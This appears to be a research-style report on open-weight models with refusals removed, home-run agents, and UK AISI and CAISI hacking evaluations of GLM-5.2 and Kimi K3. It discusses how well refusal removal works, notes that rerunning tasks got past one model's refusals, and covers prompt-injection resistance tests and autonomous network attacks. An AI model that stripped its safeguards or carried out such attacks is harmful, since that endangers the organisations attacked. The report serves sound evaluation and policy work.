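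Removing refusals also benefits ordinary users. Models sometimes refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. Young found significantly fewer refusals of this kind in 41 of the 42 versions, so an agent doing legitimate work would stop less often.

Some versions lost far more than the average. One of the 42 lost 13.2 points on a coding test. Young also made four versions as a control, to see whether a feature of some models' architecture made their refusals harder to remove. These versions did refuse less, but one lost 21.4 points on average across the five tests, including 53 points on a coding test, which left it nearly useless for programming.

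It is hard to predict which altered models will do worse on tests than their originals. Removal software commonly checks for damage by comparing how the two models begin their answers to harmless questions, but Young found no correlation between this measure and the loss in test scores. Comparing whole answers predicted the loss better, but still only roughly. A claim that an altered model stays very close to its original, even if true by the usual measure, may therefore be poor evidence that it has kept its skill.

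These comparisons have two large gaps. The 2026 tests ran with reasoning switched off, so the models did not work through problems at length before answering, although many current models do so when they act as agents. None of the comparisons includes a model above 70 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence of how much removing refusals lowers the performance of the much larger flagship models.

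### What an average can hide

In the 2025 comparison, a refusal-removed version of Yi-1.5-9B fell from 70.9% to 52.1% on school mathematics. It lost only 1.6 points on academic knowledge and 1.5 on common sense, so testing those two areas alone would have missed the large drop. Another version of the same model, with refusals removed by a different method, gained 1.5 points on the mathematics test, so removing refusals does not inevitably weaken this model's mathematics.

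Young suggests that mathematics is sensitive because each answer depends on a chain of steps, and a small disturbance early on can spoil the result. A slightly disturbed model will often still pick the right option on a multiple-choice history question. On this account, a long agent task should be more like the mathematics test, because errors accumulate over many steps. An average over both kinds of test would therefore understate the loss in a long task. For someone choosing a model to run as an agent, the sensible check is its worst score on multi-step work.

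Some changes would not appear in any test score. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) asked two original models and their refusal-removed versions to predict whether each of 60 stocks on the Warsaw exchange would rise or fall, every week for 18 weeks, for a total of 21,600 decisions including repeats. Fafuła chose this task because it is close to a coin flip, so a consistent difference between two models would reflect their inclinations rather than their skill. The originals never refused, so there were no refusals to remove.

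The altered models were nevertheless more optimistic. Given the same evidence, one predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than its original, and the other 7.4 points more often. Both also used fewer words of doubt when asked to criticize their own decisions. Stated confidence fell very slightly in one model and rose clearly in the other.

An ordinary test of formatting and instruction-following would have missed these changes. Every model gave every reply in the required format, and one altered model followed the detailed instructions exactly as well as its original, even though its judgment had shifted.

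How much this matters for agents is uncertain. An overly optimistic agent might report that a job is finished when it isn't, or continue with a plan that has already failed. Fafuła did not test for either, and the study covers one task in Polish with altered models from one publisher. The altered models changed their answers no more often than the originals when asked the same question repeatedly. The result is good evidence that removing refusals has side effects, but weak evidence of which ones would appear in other work.

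Faults can also come from the files that come with a model. One of the altered models in the study had an outdated template, the file that arranges the user's instructions into the form the model expects. The template garbled the instructions, and Fafuła had to discard the whole run and repeat it with the correct template. A home user who downloaded the same model would probably not have noticed the fault, and would have had a worse agent.

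None of these studies tested an altered model on a single job lasting hundreds of steps. The 2025 comparison left open whether such models stay stable over thousands of interactions, and the later studies did not answer that question.

### Refusal rates and competence

People who publish refusal-removed models often advertise very low refusal counts, but these can be hard to reproduce. The publisher of one altered Qwen model reported no refusals in 100 prompts. Young ran the same software on the same original model with the same default settings, and counted 59 refusals in one run and 63 in another.

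The measured response rate also depends on how refusals are counted. In part of the 2025 comparison, the models answered 72.2% of prompts according to a search for typical refusal phrases, but 95.7% according to a trained classifier. Most of the difference came from responses that included a disclaimer but still answered the prompt, much like the hedged compliance in Tech Against Terrorism's pilot.

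A response correctly counted as a non-refusal may still be off topic, vague or entirely wrong. In the main part of the 2026 study, a separate classifier judged only 75.1% of the altered models' non-refusals to be harmful answers.

Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026), in *Willing but Unable*, separate willingness from ability more directly. They wanted flawed code to train software that detects security flaws, so they asked three coding models from one family, with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, to introduce a common weakness into safe programs. The models ran on an ordinary laptop without a graphics card. The researchers checked the results with three code analyzers and then reviewed the flagged programs themselves.

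The largest original model refused every request, so testing it could not show whether it was able to do the task. The modified version refused nothing and succeeded in 88% to 97% of cases, depending on the set of programs. The 7-billion-parameter model succeeded in about 90%. Removing refusals made a very large difference here because the models were already able to do the task.

The smallest original model refused almost nothing. With refusals removed, it succeeded in 25% of cases on one set of programs and 48% on the other, slightly less than before, though the change was within the normal variation between runs. It often copied the safe code and added a comment, or edited the wrong part of the program. Carleo and colleagues conclude that removing refusals only unlocks abilities the model already has.

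The task covered only one kind of flaw, in one programming language, across 70 short programs. A longer job would probably separate the models further. But even on this task, ranking the models by refusal rate would have put them in the wrong order. On the longer programs, the original 7-billion-parameter model refused 73% of requests and still succeeded in 22% of all cases, almost as often as the 3-billion-parameter model altered to refuse nothing.

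## What an agent on one personal computer can do

Carleo and colleagues ran models with up to 14 billion parameters on a laptop and asked them to make a single edit to a short program. Someone who wants an agent for longer work will usually pick the strongest model their computer can hold. On a good gaming PC in late 2026, that is a model with about 30 billion parameters. Models of this size now do useful work over many steps, but they finish far fewer difficult tasks than the best hosted models.

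### Fitting a model into memory

To run a model at a reasonable speed, a computer has to keep the model's weights in fast memory. The weights take up a number of bytes equal to the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. A model with 27 billion parameters therefore needs 54 GB at the usual 16 bits and 13.5 GB at 4 bits.

| Model | Parameters | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 4 bits |
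|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 54 GB | 13.5 GB |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | 568 GB | 142 GB |
| GLM-5.2 | 744 billion | 1,488 GB | 372 GB |
| Kimi K3 | About 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB |

A top gaming card has 32 GB of memory and many older ones have 24 GB, so only the first of these models fits. Osman (2026), who founded a company that helps customers run AI on their own hardware, says in the talk *The Desktop Frontier* that GLM-5.2 needs something like a server with eight workstation cards.

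Real files are a little larger than the formula predicts. In *Qwen3.6-27B*, Willison (2026) tried a 4-bit file that was 16.8 GB, or about 5 bits per parameter. Compressed formats usually keep the most sensitive parts of a model at higher precision, and they store extra numbers for scaling the rest.

An agent also needs memory for its context, which is the conversation so far, including every tool result. The runner stores some intermediate results for each token in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. This cache grows with the length of the conversation. For Qwen3.8-27B, it takes 64 KB per token at 16 bits per number, calculated from the technical details published by Qwen, Alibaba's model team. Sixteen of the model's 64 layers keep a growing cache, and each of those layers has four heads that store two lists of 256 numbers per token, for a total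 of 32,768 numbers across the 16 layers.

Only 16 of the model's 64 layers use the older mechanism, whose memory use grows with the context, while the rest use one whose memory use stays fixed. A context of 65,000 tokens therefore takes about 4 GB, which fits on a 24 GB card alongside the compressed weights. The longest context the model supports without modification, 262,144 tokens, takes about 17 GB. That is more than the weights take, and the two together don't fit on a 32 GB card unless the user also compresses the cache. If all 64 layers used the older mechanism, the full context would need 69 GB. Design changes like this one have helped long agent sessions fit on home computers.

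The buying advice of Popular AI (2026), in *Qwen3.8-27B requirements*, agrees with the arithmetic: 24 GB works, 32 GB is comfortable and 48 GB removes most of the compromises. (The site links to shops that pay it a commission, but its advice includes buying an old card.)

Memory also limits speed, because the computer has to read every weight the model uses to produce a token. For a 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, that is about 40 GB per token, which limited a top laptop of 2025 to between 8 and 12 tokens a second, according to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), an article on Hugging Face's community blog. Mixture-of-experts models are faster because they use only a fraction of their weights for each token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion per token, and it ran at 40 to 60 tokens a second on the same laptop. The whole model still has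 to stay in memory, since the next token may need different weights.

Agents generate a lot of text. Qwen3.8-27B produced about 110,000 tokens per task, including its reasoning, on the broad set of tests described in *Nanbeige has released Nanbeige4.3-33B scoring 20 on the Intelligence Index* (2026), a report from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The fastest laptop in *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reads 614 GB a second from memory. With a 15 GB model file, it can therefore generate at most about 41 tokens a second, so a task of that length would take at least 45 minutes. Long contexts slow it down by another 30 to 50%, although newer models can recover some of that speed by predicting several tokens at once.

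### What quantization costs

Quantizing a model from 16 bits to 4 reduces the number of values each weight can take from 65,536 to 16, so each weight is rounded to the nearest of those 16. The rounding errors are small and partly cancel out. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* puts the usual loss at 1 to 3 points on a general index for a dense model, meaning one that uses all its weights for every token. Some models lose almost nothing because their developers release them at 4 bits, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b.

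One published version of DeepSeek V4 Flash uses even lower precision, storing most of its weights at about 2 bits and the sensitive ones at 8. This shrinks the 284-billion-parameter model to 80.8 GB, which fits on a laptop with 128 GB of memory. The article describes the loss in quality as only slightly larger than at higher precision, but gives no measurement.

An average loss of a few points on ordinary tests may be a poor guide to how well a model works as an agent, because a loop that spoils one test question can ruin an agent's whole job. In *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, Ellis (2026) reports using local Qwen models in a small software company. He names infinite loops and hallucinations as their worst trait, and saw them most when he compressed a model to fit a consumer graphics card. This is one person's experience, but the Qwen team also describes a way to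 reduce "endless repetition" in its model, at the risk of replies that mix languages.

A refusal-removed model on a home computer has often been compressed as well. Young's comparisons measured only the effect of removing refusals, so a home user may get somewhat worse performance than those scores suggest.

### How far open models trail hosted ones

In August 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that one top gaming card, costing under $2,500, could run models that matched the best in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. For open-weight models of any size, the lag is shorter. Epoch put it at three months on average in October 2025, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives four months as of May 2026. (An older Epoch estimate was 5 to 22 months, so the method matters a lot.)

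The estimated lag also depends on which tests are used. A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks measured how long after a hosted model first crossed a given score, such as 50%, an open-weight model crossed the same score. The recent lag was 4 to 6 months on public tests, whose questions anyone can download, and 8 to 10 months on private tests. Epoch found a lag of 6 to 7 months in hacking.

The private figure may be somewhat too high. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often avoid the Chinese developers' own servers and use other companies' copies of the models, which sometimes perform worse. But the analysis found that the gap was smallest in January 2025 and has grown since on both sets of tests.

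All of these figures give the age of the hosted models that today's open-weight models have caught up with. Someone deciding whether to restrict a new hosted model needs to know how long its lead will last, and nobody can measure that until open-weight models catch up with it.

Small models can look better on public tests than they are in practice, for several reasons. Questions and answers from these tests get into training data, sometimes by accident. Developers also train models on similar tasks and release the version that scores best. Epoch warned that small open models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks. This makes sense because a small model has limited capacity, and using it on the benchmarks people check produces the most visible gains.

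Older public tests also leave little room for stronger models to score higher. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen reports 89.2% for its 27-billion-parameter model and 91.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On Humanity's Last Exam, which is much harder, the scores are 30.8% and 40.0%. Qwen also reports that its model beat Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro, a coding test, 61.7% to 53.4%. But Qwen corrected faulty tasks before testing its own model and used Anthropic's published score for Opus, so the two models were not tested on exactly the same tasks.

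Scores also depend on how long a model thinks. In *Bench maxed*, a post on Qwen3.8-27B's discussion page, a user complained that the model thinks for a very long time by default, which improves its published scores, and that the table leaves out the time and tokens this takes. Another user replied that these tests require real generalization and that the model was simply better, and both users could be right.

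In October 2026, Artificial Analysis rebuilt its Intelligence Index so that 60% of it came from tests with private questions or answers. The best hosted model's lead over the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). But the developer of that open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had not yet released its weights, and the best models that people could download were 26 points behind. The new tests are also harder and cover different work, so keeping questions or answers private does not explain the whole change. Still, the three-point gap that Mozilla reported in September now looks much too small.

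### Two years on the same laptop

The most expensive MacBook Pro had 128 GB of memory in both May 2024 and May 2026. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* identifies the best open-weight model for that machine at five points in that period, using version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis index. The best score rose from 10, for Llama 3 70B, to 47, for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

Most of the rise came after mid-2025, with gpt-oss-120b and then the models of April 2026. (The article gives 14 for March 2025, down from 16 the autumn before, which must be an error because the earlier model was still available.) The scores are for uncompressed models on servers, so 47 is too high for the heavily compressed copy that fits on the laptop.

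Qwen3.6-27B, the runner-up, matters more to home users than the top-scoring model. It scored 46 and takes up 15 GB, so people with a gaming graphics card could get nearly the same performance without buying an expensive laptop.

The comparison shows that better models alone made the same computer much more useful. It doesn't support the article's claim that intelligence doubled every 10.7 months, because the index's points are not units of intelligence. The same Qwen3.8-27B weights scored 52 on version 4.1.1 of the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B*, and 20 on version 5.

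Osman expects this to continue and predicts that a single 32 GB card will run a model as good as GLM-5.2 by late 2027, an estimate he calls conservative. He relies on the "densing law", a published trend in which the number of parameters needed for a given level of performance halves every three and a half months. Going from 744 billion parameters to 27 billion takes 4.8 halvings, or about 17 months, so his date follows from the trend.

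The trend itself is less certain. It comes from the scores of 51 models, before any chat or agent training, on five public tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and short programming tasks. None of these tests involves a long agent task. If small models improve faster on public tests than on private ones, the actual date will be later.

### Scores on agent tasks

Artificial Analysis has run two models of the right size for a personal computer, Qwen3.8-27B and Nanbeige4.3-33B, on the tests in its rebuilt index. Nanbeige comes from the research team of a Chinese recruitment platform. Neither model had its refusals removed.

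| Test | Qwen3.8-27B | Nanbeige4.3-33B | Best score at the index's October launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 (coding) | 15% | 11% | 46%, Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (working through a command line) | 6% | 30% | 67%, Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| AutomationBench-AA (automating office tasks) | 48% | 53% | 78%, Gemini 4 Argon |
| Whole index | 20 | 20 | 58, Claude Opus 5.5 |

FrontierCode is the most demanding of these. It has 132 private tasks in real open-source projects, and an agent succeeds only if the project's maintainers would accept its change. An attempt that fails any essential check scores zero. The small models pass at most about a third as often as Opus 5.5. On office automation they score about two-thirds as high as the leading model, so the gap depends heavily on the kind of work.

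The two small models have the same overall score, but Nanbeige scores five times as high as Qwen3.8-27B on the command-line tasks. Qwen3.8-27B scores 6% on them, while Qwen reports 73.0% for the same model on version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench. A harder version of the test can explain some of the drop, but anyone who chose an agent by the 73% figure would have been badly misled.

Small models also store less knowledge. On HLE-Diamond, a cleaned-up version of Humanity's Last Exam, Qwen3.8-27B got 15% and Opus 5.5 got 68%. An agent with a search tool can close part of this gap if it can identify what information it lacks.

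Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B on December 4, 2026. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) describes it as designed for local use and coding. It scored 25 on the rebuilt index, five points above Qwen3.8-27B and three below OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, according to the Chinese news report *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (智东西, 2026). No other model under 150 billion parameters had scored as high. Qwen4-35B-A3B uses only 3 billion parameters per token, so it should also be much faster.

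The same report says it runs in 18 GB of memory. This fits the formula for 35 billion parameters at 4 bits, but TrustList's *Qwen4-35B-A3B* counts about 57 billion, including 20 billion in lookup tables. The 18 GB figure presumably excludes those tables, which would be kept in slower memory.

A larger model is not always more capable. Artificial Analysis' *MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B is the highest-scoring open weights model under 4B active parameters* (2026) reports that Meta's Muse Glimmer, with 30 billion parameters, scored 6, while MiniCPM5, with 15 billion, scored 11. The usual refusal-removed model has about 8 billion parameters and is made from an older model, and it is a far weaker agent than the best model a gaming PC can run.

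### Local models inside agent harnesses

People who use these agents for everyday work agree that they improved between mid-2025 and spring 2026. *Local Models Within Reach*, by a developer who had built agents on models of up to 32 billion parameters, reports that in August 2025 the models' reasoning failed after two steps. Eight months later, the developer considered local models the better choice for many agents.

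Migdał (2026), in *Qwen 3.6 27B is the sweet spot for local development*, found Qwen 3.6 27B good enough for coding on a MacBook or a gaming card with OpenCode, a coding harness, after every earlier local model had disappointed him. The laptop did become painfully hot on his knees. Osman says local models became practical a little earlier for people with more hardware, first with GLM 4.5 Air inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness. That model needed at least four gaming cards, while newer ones can do the job on one.

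Local agents can also do work other than coding. Srinath (2026) tried several open-weight models in OpenClaw, a harness for a general personal assistant, on a small desktop computer with 128 GB of memory. He writes that a year earlier, getting useful work from a model on such a device was mostly aspirational. He now concludes, in the words of his title, that *Mid-size local models are now competitive for AI Agents*.

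These are enthusiasts' reports, and people who gave up on local agents are less likely to write about them. Ellis is the most useful witness because he had work to deliver and says he had no stake in either side. His graphics card paid for itself within two or three months. He still does not trust the agent to work unsupervised. (His card was also a workstation model, well beyond what most home users own.)

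His experience fits the test scores fairly well. An agent that completes 15% of hard coding tasks can still save its owner time, as long as the owner notices when it fails.

### How errors accumulate

If a job has *n* steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds with probability *p* independently of the others, the chance of finishing the job is *p*ⁿ.

| Reliability per step | 20 steps | 100 steps |
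|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

A model can look close to the leaders on single questions and fall far behind them on long tasks, because each step is another chance to fail. If one wrong step ruins a 20-step job, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time fails nearly two times in three, while one that is right 99% of the time fails fewer than one time in five.

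Small gains in reliability at each step also compound over a long task, which helps small models. On DeepSWE 1.1, a test of software engineering, Qwen reports 13.3% for the April 2026 version of its 27-billion-parameter model and 42.2% for the August version. If each task took 20 independent steps, raising the success rate per step from about 90% to 96% would explain the difference. A modest gain in reliability can therefore turn a useless agent into a useful one within a few months. Versions with refusals removed follow soon after each release.

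If removing refusals or compressing the model makes each step less reliable, that loss also compounds over the steps of a task. A drop from 99% to 98% success per step would be hard to detect on an ordinary test, but over 100 steps it would cut the chance of completing the task from 37% to 13%.

### When retries and checks help

Real agents do better than *p*ⁿ when they can notice a mistake and try again. If the agent with 95% reliability has a perfect check after every step and one retry, a step fails only when both attempts fail, which happens one time in 400. The chance of finishing 20 steps then rises from 36% to 95%. If the check catches only half of the mistakes, the chance is 59%.

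Checking only the final result can also be enough, because the user can rerun the task if an attempt fails. An agent that succeeds 36% of the time has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. On the laptop described above, five 45-minute attempts would take less than four hours and cost only the electricity, and no provider would see the failed attempts.

This works only if something can check whether the agent succeeded. Software is unusually easy to check because a program can run its own tests and return an error message. An agent sorting files can check its work by counting them. But a persuasive, false summary of a legal document produces no error message, and an agent asked to check its own work may repeat its original mistake.

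The attempts also have to be independent. If a model lacks a fact it needs or misinterprets the task, it will tend to fail the same way every time. A mistake can also make later mistakes more likely because it stays in the conversation. The loops that Ellis describes are an extreme case. Starting again with an empty context helps keep mistakes from carrying over, but it doesn't supply the missing knowledge.

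An agent cannot undo some actions, such as deleting the only copy of a file or sending an email to the wrong person, even if a later check reveals the mistake.

Qwen warns that running its model at lower reasoning effort to save time may make a task take longer overall, because the model may analyze the problem too little, fail more often and have to retry.

A local agent is more useful to an owner who can supply the missing checks. A competent programmer can reject a bad change and tell the agent what went wrong. Someone who relies on the agent because they don't understand the work has only the automatic checks to catch its mistakes.

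## GLM-5.2 in the UK government's hacking tests

Someone who can rent a server can run a model too large for a gaming card. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on June 16, 2026, has 744 billion parameters and was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Within weeks, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US government's CAISI had tested how well it could hack. Hacking is a good test of an AI agent because it takes many steps and a computer can check whether an attack worked.

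### Why tests of the original model matter here

Both agencies tested GLM-5.2 as Z.ai published it, with its refusals in place. The results still give a fair idea of what a copy without refusals could do, because refusals rarely interfered with the tests. AISI reports that its tests of recent open-weight models were "largely unimpeded by safeguards". DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open-weight model in its study, sometimes refused tasks, mainly those that involved working out how a finished program functions, but rerunning them a few times overcame the refusals. GLM-5.2 refused none of CAISI's exploit tasks.

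GLM-5.2 hardly ever refused, so removing its refusals can't raise the scores much. The published scores are probably close to the best an altered copy would achieve with the same harness and budget, though more work on the harness might raise them. AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result.

CAISI got these results on rented data-center chips, with GLM-5.2 stored at 8 bits per weight, the precision Z.ai itself seems to use for customers. At that precision, the weights alone take up 744 GB, more than the combined memory of five Nvidia H200 chips. CAISI reproduced Z.ai's own scores on two tests to check that the compression hadn't significantly hurt performance.

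### Seventy short tasks and one long attack

AISI's July 2026 study had two parts. One was a set of 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as finding flaws in software or breaking weak encryption. AISI grades the tasks by how much experience a person would need to solve them.

| Level | Experience a person would typically need | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background but little security experience | 18 |
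| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

AISI gave each model five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and compared average success rates. It used 70 of its 96 tasks of this kind so that it could compare the new models with older ones. When it ran all 96 with twenty times as many tokens, the open-weight models still matched the same hosted models.

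The other part was a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines in four separate zones. The attack has 32 steps in a fixed order, which the agent attempts alone. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, and its score is the average number of steps it completed.

AISI measured the lag by finding the leading hosted model that performed most like each open-weight model and counting the months between their releases. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. This held at all four difficulty levels, though the expert level has only eight tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

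On the network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. It needed slightly fewer tokens than any other model to reach step 7 and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled.

AISI puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. This range slightly understates the lag for DeepSeek V4-Pro. On the network, it did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best hosted models at hacking even when new. AISI treats its network results as weaker evidence than its short-task results because it has only a few such networks.

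It isn't clear whether the lag is still shrinking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry of Epoch AI estimates a lag of 6-7 months for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. The tests and methods differ, so this doesn't show that the lag has grown. Barry's estimate is somewhat longer than the four months Epoch AI finds on general tests.

### A short lag can hide a large gap

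GLM-5.2 was only four months behind the leading models on the short tasks, but that lag doesn't show how much better they are, because those four months included an unusual amount of progress. In April 2026, two months before GLM-5.2 came out, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will make the same jump.

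CAISI turned off the filters around the hosted models for these tests, so its scores roughly measure the gap between the best open-weight model an attacker could run (*o*) and the best hosted models without those filters (*h*).

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 92.9% |
| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles) | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
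| ExploitBench (developing exploits) | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |

GLM-5.2 matches the other models on science questions but is well behind them on agent tasks, including those in PortBench, a private test.

Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than Opus 4.6, an older model than either of those, on its own new software test.

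CAISI also combined its hacking tests into one score, with a method that education researchers use for exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals the model's ability. CAISI scales the scores so that a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points ahead solves it about 91% of the time.

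By this measure, GLM-5.2 is about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, as AISI also found on its short tasks. The result is more convincing because two agencies reached it with different tests. But the method gives each model a single number for ability, so it can't show when a model is good at puzzles but poor at long attacks, as AISI's network test suggests GLM-5.2 may be.

CAISI also tested whether an outsider could hijack GLM-5.2 when it runs as an agent by hiding instructions in the emails or documents it reads. None of the public attacks CAISI tried succeeded. When CAISI used an automated system to search for better attacks, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the American hosted ones.

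All this testing came after the release. CAISI (2026) finished its assessment on July 8 and published it on July 17, a month after the model became available to download. Defenders could use the assessment to learn what to prepare for, but nobody could withdraw the model by then.

### Kimi K3 completes the network

Only a month later, on July 16, another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, launched the next strong open-weight model, Kimi K3, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. UK AISI and CAISI tested it together and published their first results between those dates, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The model's safeguards never stopped it from attempting the hacking they asked for.

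Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed all 32 steps in one of its ten runs, so the other nine must have averaged about 15.

With one success in ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The best hosted models completed the network in six and seven of ten attempts, so they are clearly more reliable, but how much more is uncertain.

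Measured by first success rather than the average, the lag is shorter than any in AISI's study. Mythos Preview was the first model of any kind to complete The Last Ones, in April 2026, and an open-weight model did so about three months later. The first success is a useful warning for defenders because an attacker who can try many targets may not need a reliable agent.

The exploit tests are less favorable to Kimi K3. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. (CAISI had earlier measured GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on the same test, so differences of two or three points mean little.) The most serious result in this test is an exploit that lets the attacker run any code on the target. Kimi K3 did not achieve this for any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models did it for 20 on average. Kimi K3 earned all its points on the earlier stages, so its overall score can make it look closer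 to Mythos Preview, which scored 57%, than it is.

### What a run costs

AISI also compared costs, using each developer's advertised prices. The short-task figures cover only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, so those costs are comparable only between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6, and between DeepSeek V4-Pro and Opus 4.5.

| Model | Network run of 100 million tokens | Average short task |
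|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | About $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | $6.12 |
| Opus 4.5 | About $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 |

One run with Opus 4.5 costs as much as about 71 runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro, but if DeepSeek V4-Pro lacks a skill the task requires, it would probably fail at the same step each time.

The prices in the table are for using each model through its developer's service, so they don't show the cost of running a private agent. Someone who wants nobody else to see the work has to rent hardware by the hour or buy it, and the cost per run then depends on how much they use it. Even so, GLM-5.2 costs little enough that money would rarely stop a criminal group from trying it, though some groups might lack the skill to set up a server.

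### Why open-weight models stall

AISI can't tell whether the models stall because they lack the hacking skill for a particular step or because they lose track of a long job. The difference matters for misuse because a person could make up for weak planning by dividing the job into parts or using a harness that keeps better notes. Missing skill is harder to make up for, since someone who could do the difficult step themselves would need the agent less.

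Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Jack Clark of Anthropic, favors the broader explanation that open-weight models can look strong but generalize less well than proprietary ones. This fits GLM-5.2 doing worse on the long attack than on the short tasks. However, Clark's employer sells hosted models, and AISI has little evidence for the difference.

TechInformed notes that the steps in the network are not equal amounts of work, and that the later ones need both longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. A model that is weak at either will therefore stall in about the same place, which makes it hard to tell which weakness stopped it.

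If the steps were equally hard and independent, a model that completes the network in one attempt out of ten would succeed at each step about 93% of the time, and a model that completes it in seven out of ten would succeed at each step about 99% of the time. So a fairly small difference in reliability at each step could explain most of the gap between Kimi K3 and the best hosted models on this test, without any difference in knowledge.

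Tests by the security company Irregular suggest that both explanations are partly right. In Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, GLM-5.2 often got through the early stages of a challenge but solved none in the set. Kimi K3 was much better at long tasks. It kept track of what it had done, read its tools' results correctly and recovered when an approach failed. On a harder set, it did relevant research into software flaws but never produced a confirmed attack from it. Better planning got it further, but it then seems to have lacked the skill to finish. It also failed to gain full control in any ExploitBench task, which suggests the same limit.

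### What the simulated network leaves out

The Last Ones is easier than a real attack on a well-defended company. Nobody monitors the network, it lacks the usual defensive software, and the agent isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI also built a route through the network, so the agent can be sure that one exists. The agent starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain.

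The simulation had no alarms, which probably inflates the results of unreliable agents most. Nine failed runs used up tokens but had no other consequence for Kimi K3. In a real company, an early failure might alert someone who then closes off the route, making the second attempt harder.

Some companies, however, have no one watching for attacks. AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. An attacker who fails at one such company can try another.

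The tests may also understate what people can do with these models, because the agents had no human help. A competent hacker could take over where GLM-5.2 stalls and then let the agent continue. Neither agency measured how far the two would get together, or how much faster the hacker would work with the agent than alone. Those results would be a better measure of uplift for skilled attackers than the number of steps an agent completes unaided.

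### The hosted models move on to a harder network

By December 2026, AISI had a much harder network, Zero Energy. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The network has stronger security than The Last Ones and no planted attack route. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the aim as testing whether a model can find and use an attack path by itself.

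AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's two newest flagship models could solve the range, which the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, but typically took 42.6 hours and cost $429. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

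These results also need some discounting because no security team was defending the network and a setup error gave the model a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. OpenAI's hacking safeguards were off as well, so an ordinary customer could not expect the same help. The result therefore measures *h*, the ability that the company's restrictions are supposed to keep from attackers.

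AISI has reported Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, although it expects to test other companies' models later. An open-weight model that completes the easier network one time in ten would probably fail Zero Energy. But GLM-5.3 replaced GLM-5.2 as the best open-weight model at hacking in CAISI's September assessment, as Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) note in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*.

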